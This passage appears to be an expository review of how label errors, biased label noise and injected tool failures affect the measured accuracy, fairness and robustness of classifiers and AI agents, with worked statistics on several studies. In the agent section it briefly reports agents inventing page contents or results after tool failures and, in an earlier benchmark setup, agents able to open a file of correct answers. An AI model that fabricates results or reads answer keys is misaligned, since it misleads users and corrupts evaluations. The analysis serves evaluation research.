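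For someone choosing a model, the most useful doses are the fault rates in their own data, perhaps 5% missing values and 1% wrong labels, because the spread then describes the differences they are likely to see. Researchers without a particular use in mind can report the whole curve for each fault, or choose doses that harm a reference model equally, though the result then depends on the reference model.

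Foroni, Lissandrini and Velegrakis (2021), in *Estimating the extent of the effects of data quality through observations*, argue that data quality can't be judged without considering the task. *The F4U System for Understanding the Effects of Data Quality* (2021) describes their program, which damages a data set step by step and records how much the result of the task changes. It measures quality as a correlation factor between the damage and the change. Budach and colleagues refer to a sensitivity factor that Foroni's group calculates from such results, and note that the group's experiments covered only three models on one data set.

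Such a factor ties the measurement to a task, but it doesn't make doses of different faults equal. An ordinary correlation coefficient would also ignore the size of the loss, so a model that loses a tenth of a point at every step and one that loses five points would both have a perfect correlation. The slope would distinguish them, but it depends on the units of the damage, so missing values and wrong labels would again be hard to compare.

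### Wrong labels in the test set

The clustering algorithms don't use the labels, so wrong labels can't affect the clusters they find. Their scores still fell when the Potsdam group damaged the labels, because the group compared the clusters with the damaged labels. Wrong test labels likewise lower a classifier's score without changing its predictions.

Suppose a classifier with two classes has a true accuracy of a, and each test label is flipped independently with probability p. The classifier gets credit when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. Its measured accuracy is therefore, on average,

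a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = p + a(1 − 2p).

With a true accuracy of 90% and 10% wrong labels, the measured accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Someone who knows p, the share of wrong labels, can recover the true accuracy by subtracting p from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2p. Here, (0.82 − 0.10)/0.8 gives 0.90.

When a fraction p of the test labels is wrong, the measured gap between two models shrinks to 1 − 2p times its true size. A true gap of 5 points appears as 4 with 10% wrong labels and as 1 with 40%. The smaller gap is harder to tell from chance because its random variation stays about the same. Wrong labels change which classifier is scored as correct when the two disagree, but not how often they disagree. To detect the gap equally reliably, researchers need about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many test records, or 56% more at p = 0.1.

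Wrong labels in the test set also change measures of robustness. If faults in training lower a model's true accuracy from 90% to 84%, its measured accuracy on a test set with 10% wrong labels falls from 82% to 77.2%. The relative loss of accuracy (RLA) is then 5.9% instead of 6.7%, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The equalized loss of accuracy (ELA) is 27.8% instead of 17.8%, because it counts the wrong labels as the model's errors.

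The Potsdam group found that 20% wrong test labels lowered measured performance by up to about 10%. According to the formula, if a share p of the test labels is wrong, the measured accuracy of a classifier with true accuracy a falls by p(2a − 1). With 20% wrong labels, the drop is 10 points for a true accuracy of 75% and 16 points for 90%, so it is larger for better classifiers. The group measured F1 rather than accuracy, so its result matches the formula only approximately.

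It also warns that people might discard a good model, because the classifiers on the telephone data seemed worse than a simple baseline when 40% of the test labels were wrong. But it measured the baseline only on clean labels, and the baseline's score would also change on the faulty ones. Independent flips with a probability below 50% shrink a gap in accuracy but can't reverse it on average, so comparing accuracies on the same faulty labels would still favour the better model.

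Wrong labels in both the training and test data can be more misleading. If every label is flipped and a classifier learns the flipped labels with 90% accuracy, it scores 90% on an equally flipped test set, although its true accuracy is 10%. This may explain why the classifiers' scores in Potsdam began to rise again when the group flipped most of the labels in both parts. A test set from the same faulty source can't reveal such an error, so at least some of the test labels need an independent check.

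Real labelling errors are rarely independent of what a model finds difficult. Budach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, who estimated that 3.3% of the labels in the test sets they examined were wrong, and found that even small increases in wrong labels could change which model scored higher. The wrong labels sometimes favoured a more complex model when a smaller one would have been good enough with correct labels. Independent flips at such low rates would not reverse the order of two models on average, so a reversal that isn't due to chance must come from errors that favour one model, for instance because it has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data.

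## Biased labels, accuracy and fairness

The Potsdam group scattered its wrong labels at random, but real labelling errors often fall mainly on one group of people. For example, a clinic that poor patients rarely visit will miss more of their illnesses and list many of these patients as healthy. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared errors of this kind with random ones. They tested 22 kinds of classifier on 15 tables, and measured both the models' performance and how equally they treated different groups. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that also set the level of label noise deliberately, but to study methods for repairing wrong labels.

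Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, had collected the 15 tables to study models used on a different population from the one they were trained on. The smallest table has 2,220 training records on home-equity loans, and the largest has 4 million on public health insurance. The task for each table is to predict the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether someone has high blood pressure.

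Jackson and colleagues damaged the training labels in two main ways. With random noise, every label has the same chance of flipping, from 5% to 50%. With what they call biased noise, only labels within a chosen group flip, at a rate of 30% and mainly in one direction. They based the choice of groups on research into real errors and disparities. These are some of them:

| Data set | Group whose labels flip | Share of training records | Main direction |
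|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | people in poverty | 24.9% | yes to no |
| Unemployment | a group defined by race | 23.4% | no to yes |
| Colleges with low completion rates | a group defined by veteran status | 25.5% | no to yes |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | a group defined by age | 30.4% | yes to no |
| Sepsis | patients with a high heart rate | 19.0% | no to yes |

### Random flips: accuracy and AUC

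The group published averages for eight models, with 30% and 40% noise combined as "high". AUC here runs from 0 to 100, so random guessing scores 50.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, high noise | AUC, clean | AUC, high noise | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | 85.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 79.0 | 15 |
| CatBoost | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 78.8 | 15 |
| FT Transformer | 85.1 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 13 |
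| Multilayer perceptron | 83.2 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 15 |
| ResNet | 83.8 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 15 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 83.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 15 |
| Group DRO | 82.0 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 70.6 | 9 |
| MixUp | 77.1 | 73.5 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 9 |

CatBoost and Robust-GBDT are forms of gradient boosting, and Robust-GBDT adds a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. The FT Transformer is a neural network that weighs a record's features against one another. Group DRO trains a network to do well on the group where it currently performs worst, and MixUp trains a network on blends of pairs of records.

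Accuracy understates how much random noise harms the best models. From clean data to high noise, CatBoost loses 1.5 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUC, while Robust-GBDT loses 1.1 and 4.0.

The loss of accuracy is small largely because of class imbalance in the test data. Only 3.4% of the people in the unemployment test set are unemployed, so a model that always answers "no" is right 96.6% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would average about 79% accuracy across all 15 test sets, based on the class shares that Gardner and colleagues list. CatBoost's clean accuracy is only 5.9 points above this baseline, and high noise removes a quarter of that margin. The SVM falls slightly below the baseline with high noise. Even without noise, MixUp is below the baseline for its nine data sets, which is also about 79%, so its robustness is of little use.

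AUC has a different baseline from accuracy. CatBoost's AUC starts 34 points above guessing and loses 5.2 of those points, or 15%. As a share of the margin over a useless model, accuracy therefore falls more than AUC, although it loses fewer points. The chromatography study had a similar problem with MSE and R², because which metric seemed more sensitive depended on what the change was divided by. Both accuracy and AUC are still worth reporting, since neither can be calculated from the other. A bank that ranks its applicants and investigates the riskiest hundred needs a good ranking, and a drop in AUC shows that noise has damaged the ranking even if very few yes/no decisions have changed.

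### What "no significant degradation" can hide

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the best models are robust to random noise of up to 40%, because a statistical test found no significant degradation. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether the average scores at different noise levels differ by more than expected from the spread of scores within each level. They then used Tukey's test, which compares the levels in pairs.

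Here the spread within a level comes from very different data sets. In the results of Gardner and colleagues, CatBoost's clean accuracy ranges from 66% on hospital readmissions to 99% on sepsis, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. With 15 data sets at each noise level, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

11.4 × √(2/15) ≈ 4.2 points.

An average drop would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant in a single comparison, and about 12 points under Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing all six noise levels with one another. The group's own results are consistent with this estimate, since it reports that a mean difference of about 5.9 points was not significant (p ≈ 0.70). The drop at 50% noise was significant, but at that level the labels in a two-class problem are random.

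Scores vary far less with chance in training than with the choice of data set. Gardner and colleagues retrained five models on three of the tables with new random seeds, and nearly all the accuracies agreed within their margins of error. Comparing each data set's score under noise with its own clean score would therefore be a much more sensitive test, because the differences between data sets would cancel out. The averages suggest that this test would find a decline, since all eight models have lower accuracy and AUC at medium noise than at none, and lower still at high noise. The best models lose about one to one and a half points of accuracy on average, so "no degradation" is not a fair summary of the results.

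The averages also cover different data sets. Group DRO and MixUp have no results for six of them, because five have no separate subpopulations to train on and the sixth has more than 700, too many to be practical. The FT Transformer has none for the two intensive-care sets, which have too many columns for it. These gaps hardly affect the clean scores. CatBoost's average accuracy in the TableShift results is 85.2% on all 15 sets, 85.7% on the 13 that the FT Transformer covers and 85.3% on the nine that Group DRO and MixUp cover.

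The two missing tables may matter more for the losses. Jackson and colleagues found that CatBoost lost more accuracy on tables with more columns, with a correlation of 0.75, and AUC also tended to fall more on wide tables. The transformer's average therefore leaves out two of the tables on which a large loss was most likely. Its AUC falls by 1.5 points, compared with 5.2 for CatBoost, and part of that advantage could come from the missing tables. Averaging both models over the same 13 tables would show whether it does.

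### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose a model predicts "yes" or "no" for people in two groups. Each definition requires one or two rates to be the same in both:

- Equality of opportunity: among people whose true answer is yes, the same share get a "yes" (the true positive rate).
- Equalized odds: the true positive rate is equal, and so is the false positive rate, the share of true noes who get a "yes".
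- Demographic parity: the same share of each group gets a "yes", whatever the true answers are.
- Predictive parity: the same share of the "yes" predictions is correct.

Unfairness is the gap between the groups, so 0 is best. A model usually can't satisfy all four fairness criteria. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 100 true yeses in the first and 200 in the second. A model that finds 80% of the true yeses and wrongly flags 10% of the noes in each group satisfies equality of opportunity and equalized odds exactly. But it predicts "yes" for 170 people in the first group and 240 in the second, and 47% of those predictions are correct in the first group compared with 67% in the second.

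Even random noise can change these gaps. If 20% of all labels flip in a group where 5% are true yeses, 23% of the recorded labels will be yeses, and only about one in six of those will be real. In a group with 40% true yeses, almost three in four of the recorded yeses will be real. The same fault rate therefore leaves the first group with much worse training data. On the college data, 30% random noise nearly doubled the SVM's equalized-odds gap between veterans and non-veterans, from 0.065 to 0.124, but it widened a gap only slightly on the blood-pressure data and narrowed one on the hospital readmissions data.

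### Why aimed flips do more harm

Under biased noise, ResNet's AUC fell by 4.4% on average, although only about 7% of all labels were wrong. Random noise had to reach 30% to 40% to do similar damage. Fairness also got worse, with the equality-of-opportunity gap growing by 0.216 on average across the 12 classifiers that Jackson and colleagues compare in detail. For equalized odds, the average increase reached 0.348 for some models. Predictive parity hardly changed for some models and worsened by 0.102 for others.

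A short calculation shows why the direction of the flips matters. Suppose the true chance of a yes for people with certain features is p, and a model that has learned the recorded labels perfectly predicts "yes" when the recorded label is more likely to be yes than no. If labels flip at random with a probability below 50%, the usual limit for two classes, the recorded label is still more likely to be yes whenever p is above 50%, and no whenever p is below it. The noise therefore makes the correct decision harder to learn but doesn't change it.

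If labels in one group flip only from no to yes, with probability q, a member whose true chance of a yes is p has a recorded yes with probability p + q(1 − p). With q at 30%, this exceeds one half when p is above 0.286, so the model flags members of that group at a true risk of 29% and everyone else at 50%. If labels flip only from yes to no, the probability is p(1 − q), which exceeds one half when p is above 0.714. In the blood-pressure data, a poor person would then need a true risk of 71% before the model predicted high blood pressure.

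More data helps against random noise because the errors average out, but with biased noise it only makes the model learn the shifted threshold more precisely.

The calculation describes an ideal learner, and the results on individual data sets are less consistent. With ResNet, both AUC and fairness got worse on the voting and sepsis data. On the income and health-insurance data, fairness got much worse while AUC barely changed. On the hospital-death data, AUC fell sharply while fairness stayed fairly stable.

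In some data sets, the share of wrong labels was also probably well below 7%, which makes the damage more striking. The reported overall noise rates, from 5.7% to 9.99%, are 30% of each targeted group's share of the records. That would be right if 30% of all labels in the targeted group flipped, but in the blood-pressure data only "yes" labels flip, so the true rate should be lower. In the data on hospital deaths, the reported rate would require about 9% of all labels to change, mostly from "died" to "survived", although fewer than 9% of the patients died.

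Unlike random noise, biased noise is concentrated in one group and flips labels mostly in one direction. Jackson and colleagues compared the two at equal overall rates, for CatBoost on the blood-pressure data, and accuracy fell faster under biased noise. But at an equal overall rate, the targeted group has about four times as many wrong labels under biased noise as under random noise. Flipping 30% of that group's labels in both directions would show how much of the harm comes from concentration alone. By the calculation above, concentration should account for the smaller part of the harm.

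### The unemployment data

On the unemployment data, accuracy stayed at about 97% under biased noise while several fairness measures got much worse. The shifted threshold can produce this pattern. Suppose 3.4% of the targeted group is unemployed, and 2% of its members have a true risk between 29% and 50%, averaging 38%. The biased model flags these people and the clean one doesn't. Flagging them is wrong 62% of the time instead of right 62% of the time. But they make up only 2% of a group that is 23.4% of the data, so overall accuracy falls by

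0.234 × 0.02 × (0.62 − 0.38) ≈ 0.001,

or a tenth of a point. The same people include 0.02 × 0.38 / 0.034, or 22%, of the group's unemployed members. The true positive rate in the group therefore rises by 22 points while it stays the same for everyone else.

This gap can hurt or help the targeted group depending on how people use the prediction, so its size alone doesn't show which is happening. The group gets more help if an agency offers it to the people the model flags, but fewer loans if a lender turns those people down.

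Biased label noise widened the fairness gaps much more in some models than in others. Logistic regression had gaps of about 0.16 with clean labels, but its equality-of-opportunity gap reached 0.79 under biased noise. Label Group DRO, a model designed to cope with changes in the share of positive labels, started with a gap of at most 0.013, which grew by about 0.9. The two transformers tested, TabTransformer and the FT Transformer, started near 0 and ended with demographic-parity gaps of up to 0.144.

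The largest gaps are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 97%. A gap of 0.79 in the true positive rate means the model finds at least 79% of the unemployed people in one group. If only one in five of its "yes" predictions in that group were right, the false alarms would lower overall accuracy to about 95%. The accuracy figure may hold only for some of the models, or the researchers may have divided the two rates instead of subtracting them, since they call one of their measures a ratio. A value of 0.79 could then mean the model finds 24% of the unemployed in one group and 5% in the other, which is unequal but much less extreme.

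A gap of zero can also be misleading. A model that always predicts "no" has true and false positive rates of zero in both groups, so it perfectly satisfies equality of opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity. An accuracy of about 97% doesn't rule this out. In the TableShift results, however, the FT Transformer reached 97.3% on clean data, 0.7 points better than always predicting "no", so it must have correctly flagged at least a fifth of the unemployed. If the transformer in *Fault Lines* did the same, its good fairness score wasn't just a result of always predicting "no". Reporting the true positive rate for each group would show whether it did.

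### A 700% increase

The study's most dramatic figure also comes from the unemployment data. According to the abstract, 30% biased noise increased the multilayer perceptron's predictive-parity gap by 700%. The detailed results also give a rise of up to 700%, but for a different fault, which flips labels only for people who belong to two groups at once.

A 700% increase multiplies a number by eight. A gap that grows from 0.10 to 0.80 has increased by 700%, and so has one that grows from 0.002 to 0.016, a change few people would notice. Since the gap can't exceed 1, one that grew by 700% must have started at 0.125 or less. If a model's gap starts at 0, any increase is infinite in percentage terms.

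Small starting values are also uncertain, because predictive parity counts only the people the model flags, and a cautious model flags very few on these data. The unemployment test set has 161,365 people, about 38,000 of them in the targeted group if its make-up matches the training data. If the model flags 1% of that group and is right half the time, the standard error of the share it gets right is about 0.026. A clean gap of 0.01 would then be indistinguishable from zero, even though everything else is divided by it.

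The same caution applies to other percentages in the study, such as the 169% and 173% increases in unfairness for FairGS, a method meant to make models fairer. By contrast, the change on the college data from 0.065 to 0.124 shows both how large the gap was and how much it grew, which "nearly doubled" alone would not.

### The best trial or the average trial

Before training a model, developers choose settings such as how fast it learns and how strongly to penalise complicated solutions. They usually try many combinations and keep the best. Gardner and colleagues ran 100 trials for each model, and Jackson and colleagues followed their set-up.

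The FT Transformer's robustness depends heavily on this search. When random label noise rose from zero to 30%, it lost 0.8% of its accuracy in the best trial but an average of 2.2% over all trials. Boosting models lost little by either measure. The group's main table of random-noise results appears to report best trials, since its SVM figures match the drop in best accuracy given in the text.

Someone who copies settings from another project should expect a loss closer to the average, and could do much worse with an unlucky choice. Someone who tunes the model can expect a smaller loss, because the average includes settings that any reasonable search would reject. But they need trustworthy labels for comparing trials to get near the best one. Random errors in the validation labels shrink the measured differences between trials, just as they do between models on a faulty test set. Biased errors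 may favour the settings that produce models that best learn the bias. A small set of checked labels, used only for choosing settings, would help in both cases.

The distinction also affects the study's most surprising finding, that a transformer can beat boosting under biased noise. The group considers XGBoost the most robust boosting model, but the FT Transformer had a higher best AUC on 10 of 13 data sets, and its average loss of AUC was a third smaller. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would still have the higher AUC on at least 10 of the 13 data sets about 9% of the time.

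Comparing models by their best trials favours the model whose results vary more. The transformer's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2% across trials, against 2.0% for XGBoost. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of 100 trials would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 15 points for the transformer and 5 for XGBoost. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the transformer's true advantage is smaller, but the comparison still favours it. On average across all trials, the transformer degraded more than XGBoost. Boosting remains the safer choice for a user with little time for tuning or no reliable validation labels.

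Jackson and colleagues hypothesize that the transformer's attention mechanism, which adjusts each feature's weight from record to record, may reduce the influence of corrupted information, while boosting builds its trees around it. For some other models, a simpler explanation is that they learn less from their data and so learn less of the bias in it. TabTransformer's equalized-odds gap grew by only 0.037, compared with 0.254 for ResNet, but TabTransformer was also among the less accurate models in the TableShift comparison.

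### Repairing fairness with faulty labels

The study includes three methods that add a fairness requirement to LightGBM, another boosting model. FairEG was the most stable, losing 0.8% to 3.6% of its AUC under biased noise, but its AUC on clean data was about 64 on a 100-point scale, 24% lower than CatBoost's. FairGS became much less fair, and FairRS did worst, even though the researchers had given all three methods an advantage by specifying which feature the noise depended on.

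Requiring demographic parity generally gave steadier results than requiring equalized odds. This makes sense because equalized odds compares predictions with the training labels, which are wrong in the group the requirement should protect. Demographic parity uses only the predictions and the group, so wrong labels can't distort the requirement itself.

Protecting one group can also leave another unprotected. When noise affected only people in two groups at once, such as migrants of a certain race (4.4% of the unemployment data), CatBoost's accuracy fell by just 0.12%. When it affected anyone in either group (35.5% of the records), AUC dropped by about 7%. The fairness methods helped only when their requirement matched the feature behind the errors. In another experiment, on hospital readmissions, labels were less reliable the older the patient was, yet patients in their thirties had a wider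 equalized-odds gap than older ones. The researchers' explanation is that inflated labels among older patients distorted the false-alarm rate.

Jackson and colleagues tested only yes/no questions, though they think their main insights probably extend to other tasks. They also note that 15 data sets give little statistical power for linking a data set's properties to robustness. Another limitation is that the "clean" diabetes data may already contain the kind of biased error that the experiment injects. Its label records whether someone has ever been told that they have diabetes, and people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have been told. A model trained on these labels could look fair when tested against them and still miss many undiagnosed patients.

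## AI agents given faulty tool results

An AI agent works in steps, whereas the models discussed so far turn a record or a picture into an answer in one go. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses an action such as searching the web or looking up a booking. Software called a tool carries out the action, and the model reads the result before choosing what to do next. Tool results are data in use, and they can contain data faults, such as a failed search, a flight record with its price missing, or a wrong price. A fault in an early step can affect every later one.

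At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, injected faults into the tool calls of 15 models. Robustness to faults is one of twelve measures in their study, which fall into four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness: how well the success rate holds up when tools fail, when data arrive in a different format, or when the user words the request differently.
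- Predictability: whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is higher on the tasks it gets right.
- Safety: how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

### Tasks and models

The group used two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, running code or reading files, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group kept the remaining 26.

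The group tested models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The OpenAI models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5 and two settings of GPT-5.2. The Google models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and the Anthropic models were Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The protocol specifies five runs of each task without faults.

### How many faults reach the agent

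A wrapper around the tools injects a fault into each call with 20% probability. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% are server errors, 20% are rate-limit errors and 15% are network failures. The other 10% damage the response by cutting it short (5%), garbling it (3%) or leaving it empty (2%). None of the seven fault types returns a plausible but wrong value, such as a fare of $210 instead of $120.

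Only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent, although 20% are given one. According to the published pseudocode, the wrapper itself retries a failed call up to three times, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Out of 1,000 calls, 200 get a fault, 140 still have it after the first retry, 70 after the second and 21 after the third. Only about 2 of those 21 contain damaged data. A task with ten calls has a 19% chance (1 − 0.979¹⁰) of returning at least one fault to the agent, so only about five of the 26 τ-bench tasks would be affected.

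Automatic retries are realistic. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several agent-building toolkits that offer them, including a Google plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times. But with automatic retries, the experiment partly measures the wrapper's ability to recover instead of the model's.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope well with technical failures but often do worse when someone rewords the request. On GAIA, scores for reworded requests range from 0.66 to 1.00. The low fault rate also complicates this main finding, because rewording affects every task, while most short tasks in the fault experiment contain no fault. The group tested only one fault rate, so there is no degradation curve to show where the agents would start to fail.

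### A ratio with a cap

If A0 is the success rate without faults and Ax the rate with them, the fault score is

R = min(Ax / A0, 1).

Without the cap, this is 1 minus the relative loss of accuracy (RLA). Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public results page, averages the scores over both sets of tasks. These are the results for all 15 agents, in order of accuracy:

| Agents | Success without faults | Fault score |
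|---|---|---|
| Seven most accurate | 80.0%, 79.1%, 79.0%, 74.6%, 71.1%, 66.5%, 62.2% | 1.00, 0.98, 0.95, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.97 |
| Next five | 52.8%, 50.3%, 49.9%, 46.7%, 44.2% | 0.88, 1.00, 1.00, 0.81, 0.92 |
| Three least accurate | 27.9%, 27.6%, 16.7% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

GPT-5.5 is the agent at 71.1%, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning is at 46.7%, and Claude 3 Haiku is last.

Like RLA, the fault score can make a weak model look better than it is. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 20.5% and a perfect fault score. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports the same fault score and a success rate of 79.5%. If faults changed neither model's success rate, the equalized loss of accuracy (ELA) would be 388% for Claude 3 Haiku and 26% for GPT-5.5.

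Capping the ratio at 1.00 hides any improvement under faults. An agent that went from 50% to 60% gets the same 1.00 as one that stayed at 50%. On GAIA alone, ten of the 15 agents score 1.00, and exact ties are unlikely, so several of them probably did better with faults than without. Such gains are almost certainly due to chance. If some agents gain 5% by chance, a 5% loss in another agent is weak evidence that faults harmed it. Reporting the uncapped ratio would let readers compare the losses with these gains.

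### Why one run is not enough

A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so if damaging the picture changes the answer, the damage is the cause. An agent, however, can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next with no fault injected. The group set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, where the provider allows this. Even then, small rounding differences on busy servers can change a word, which can lead to a different search.

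The published scores show how often this happens. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if half of them succeed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. That success rate is possible with three runs of the 26 tasks (47 successes out of 78), but not with five. With three runs, a task with a split result scores 1/9, so an average of 0.795 means the runs agreed on 20 tasks and split on 6. Any two of these clean runs would differ on about 4 of the 26 tasks, or 15%.

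Suppose, then, that an agent completes 35 of 50 tasks without faults (70%) and 31 with them (62%). Its fault score is 0.62/0.70, or 0.89. If the two results came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30/50 + 0.62 × 0.38/50) ≈ 0.094.

The 95% interval for the drop is then 8 ± 18.5 points, which includes no drop at all and even a sizeable gain.

Running the same 50 tasks with and without faults makes the comparison more precise, but the agent's results still vary between runs. If it is about as inconsistent as GPT-5.2, about eight outcomes will change between two runs even without faults. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the probability of a net loss of four or more tasks is 37/256, or 14%. One run with faults and one without are therefore not enough to show that the faults did any harm.

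Repeating the runs solves most of this problem, but only if the researchers repeat the faulty ones too:

| Runs of each task | Standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clean, 1 faulty | 5.7 points | 8 ± 11 points |
| 5 clean, 1 faulty | 4.4 points | 8 ± 9 points |
| 5 clean, 5 faulty | 2.5 points | 8 ± 5 points |

Only the last design distinguishes the drop from chance. These intervals apply to the 50 tasks tested, and a prediction of the drop on new tasks would be more uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues specify five clean runs but not the number of faulty runs.

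The cap makes chance variation harder to recognise. With one run of each kind, an agent unaffected by faults would score 1.00 about half the time and less otherwise, averaging about 0.97. Scores between 0.95 and 0.99, like several in the table, are therefore no evidence of harm.

Other researchers have built controls for variation between runs into their test software. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a fault injector for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One setting passes every result through unchanged, so researchers can measure how much outcomes vary without faults. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record every tool response in a normal run and then replay the run with one response damaged. The other responses stay the same until the agent does something different, which removes one source of variation, though the model's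 own variation remains.

### Were the more capable models more robust?

Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness generally improves with model size. The table partly fits this pattern, since the seven most accurate agents average 0.98 on the fault score and the next five average 0.92, but the three least accurate all score 1.00. Those three may complete mainly short tasks, with few tool calls that could fail, although Rabanser and colleagues found no clear link between difficulty and robustness on GAIA. The score is also capped at 1.00, so any chance gains become perfect scores.

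The lower average in the middle group depends heavily on one result. Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives GPT-5.2 a success rate of 33.2% on GAIA and a fault score of 0.62, so with faults it succeeded on only about 21% of the questions. That is a loss of around 21 questions out of 165, more than chance would normally produce. But the same model scored 1.00 on τ-bench. Also, if only 2.1% of calls fail, losing 38% of the successes would require at least 23 calls per question on average, even if every fault that got through made the model fail the question. GPT-5.2 may be fragile on long tasks, or something else may have gone wrong in that experiment.

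Smaller losses deserve less attention. In an earlier version of the results, Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 42.3% and a fault score of 0.81. With 26 tasks, that score means the agent completed about two fewer tasks when faults were injected.

The scores also depend on the software around the model. The earlier edition of Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* lists four of 12 agents with a fault score below 0.90. In the final edition, only GPT-5.2 is below that level. Between editions, the group added newer models and repaired the software. Before the repairs, agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and a missing component made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Nobody can tell from the two editions how much each change contributed.

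Other studies give little reason to expect capability alone to solve the problem. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, which also tests wrong words and invalid data types, is subtitled "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". More elaborate agents aren't necessarily more robust either. When several problems occurred together in *ReliabilityBench* (2026), ReAct, a simple design that alternates between reasoning and acting, held up better than Reflexion, which adds written self-criticism. However, that comparison used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old.

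### Recovering, noticing and failing safely

Rabanser and colleagues illustrate fault robustness with a research assistant whose search tool stops working. A good agent retries, tries another search engine and mentions in its report that one source was unavailable. A bad one takes the error to mean there are no results, gives up, or invents the page's contents.

The fault score can't distinguish most of these cases, because it counts only whether the final answer is right. Suppose two airline agents both go from 35 successes to 31. The first tells four customers that the booking system is down and passes them to a colleague. The second gives four customers the wrong refund. Both agents score 0.89. The study measures confidence and rule violations, but not how faults change them. Calculating these measures separately for the faulty runs would show whether agents become less confident and break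 more rules when their tools fail.

Several other studies score these outcomes separately. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats invented results after a tool failure as a separate outcome and checks them against the truth. It reports that asking an agent to reflect on its mistakes doesn't make recovery reliable, and proposes a monitor that bases its decisions on the actual tool outputs. *Same Error, Different Recovery* records whether the agent's next action is to retry, fix the call or stop. It also cites an experiment in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. Repeated calls like these can look like recovery if the tool happens to start working again.

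An agent can react to a timeout because it gets an error message, but a wrong fare looks like any other fare. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents in 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault, including out-of-date values. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used the wrong tool output and gave no sign of a problem. These scores are much further below the maximum than the Princeton scores, as expected given that nine tenths of the Princeton faults come with an error message.

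Whether an agent should have noticed a fault depends on what else it saw. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the correct value in time, reveal it only after the agent has acted on the wrong one, or never reveal it. If an agent reads a fare of $210 and the payment page then shows $120, an agent that still charges $210 has failed to notice the fault. If every page shows $210, the agent could not have known the fare was wrong. A fair detection score would count only cases where the correct value appeared before the agent acted.

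### Is a separate measure necessary?

One objection to the Princeton metrics is that they are redundant, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so developers can work on raising the success rate. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be completely confident without ever being wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect. Two agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks can be very different to work with. If one always fails on the same tasks, its owner can give those to a person, but if the other fails on different tasks each time, someone has to check all of its work.

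Even a perfect success rate with working tools doesn't show what an agent will do when one of them breaks. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 succeeds on 33.2% of questions without faults and the agent just above it in accuracy succeeds on 34.4%, yet their fault scores are 0.62 and 1.00, respectively. Rerunning both agents with new random faults would show how much of the difference in fault scores is due to chance.

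## From measuring each model to comparing models

A model's vulnerability profile is a table of how much performance it loses for each fault, severity and metric. If model A loses more than model B in every cell, and by more than chance would explain, A is more vulnerable on that data set. Real profiles are seldom so clear. A may lose more to wrong labels and B more to missing values, or the gap may be no larger than the variation between runs. A researcher who claims that one model is more vulnerable then has to state which faults and severities the claim covers, and show that the gap would probably appear again if the experiment were repeated.

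Vulnerability also differs from performance under faults, since one model's score can drop more than another's and still be higher. To compare vulnerability, researchers subtract model B's loss from model A's. The result depends on four scores (each model's A0 and Ax), all of which are subject to chance.

### Where the variation comes from

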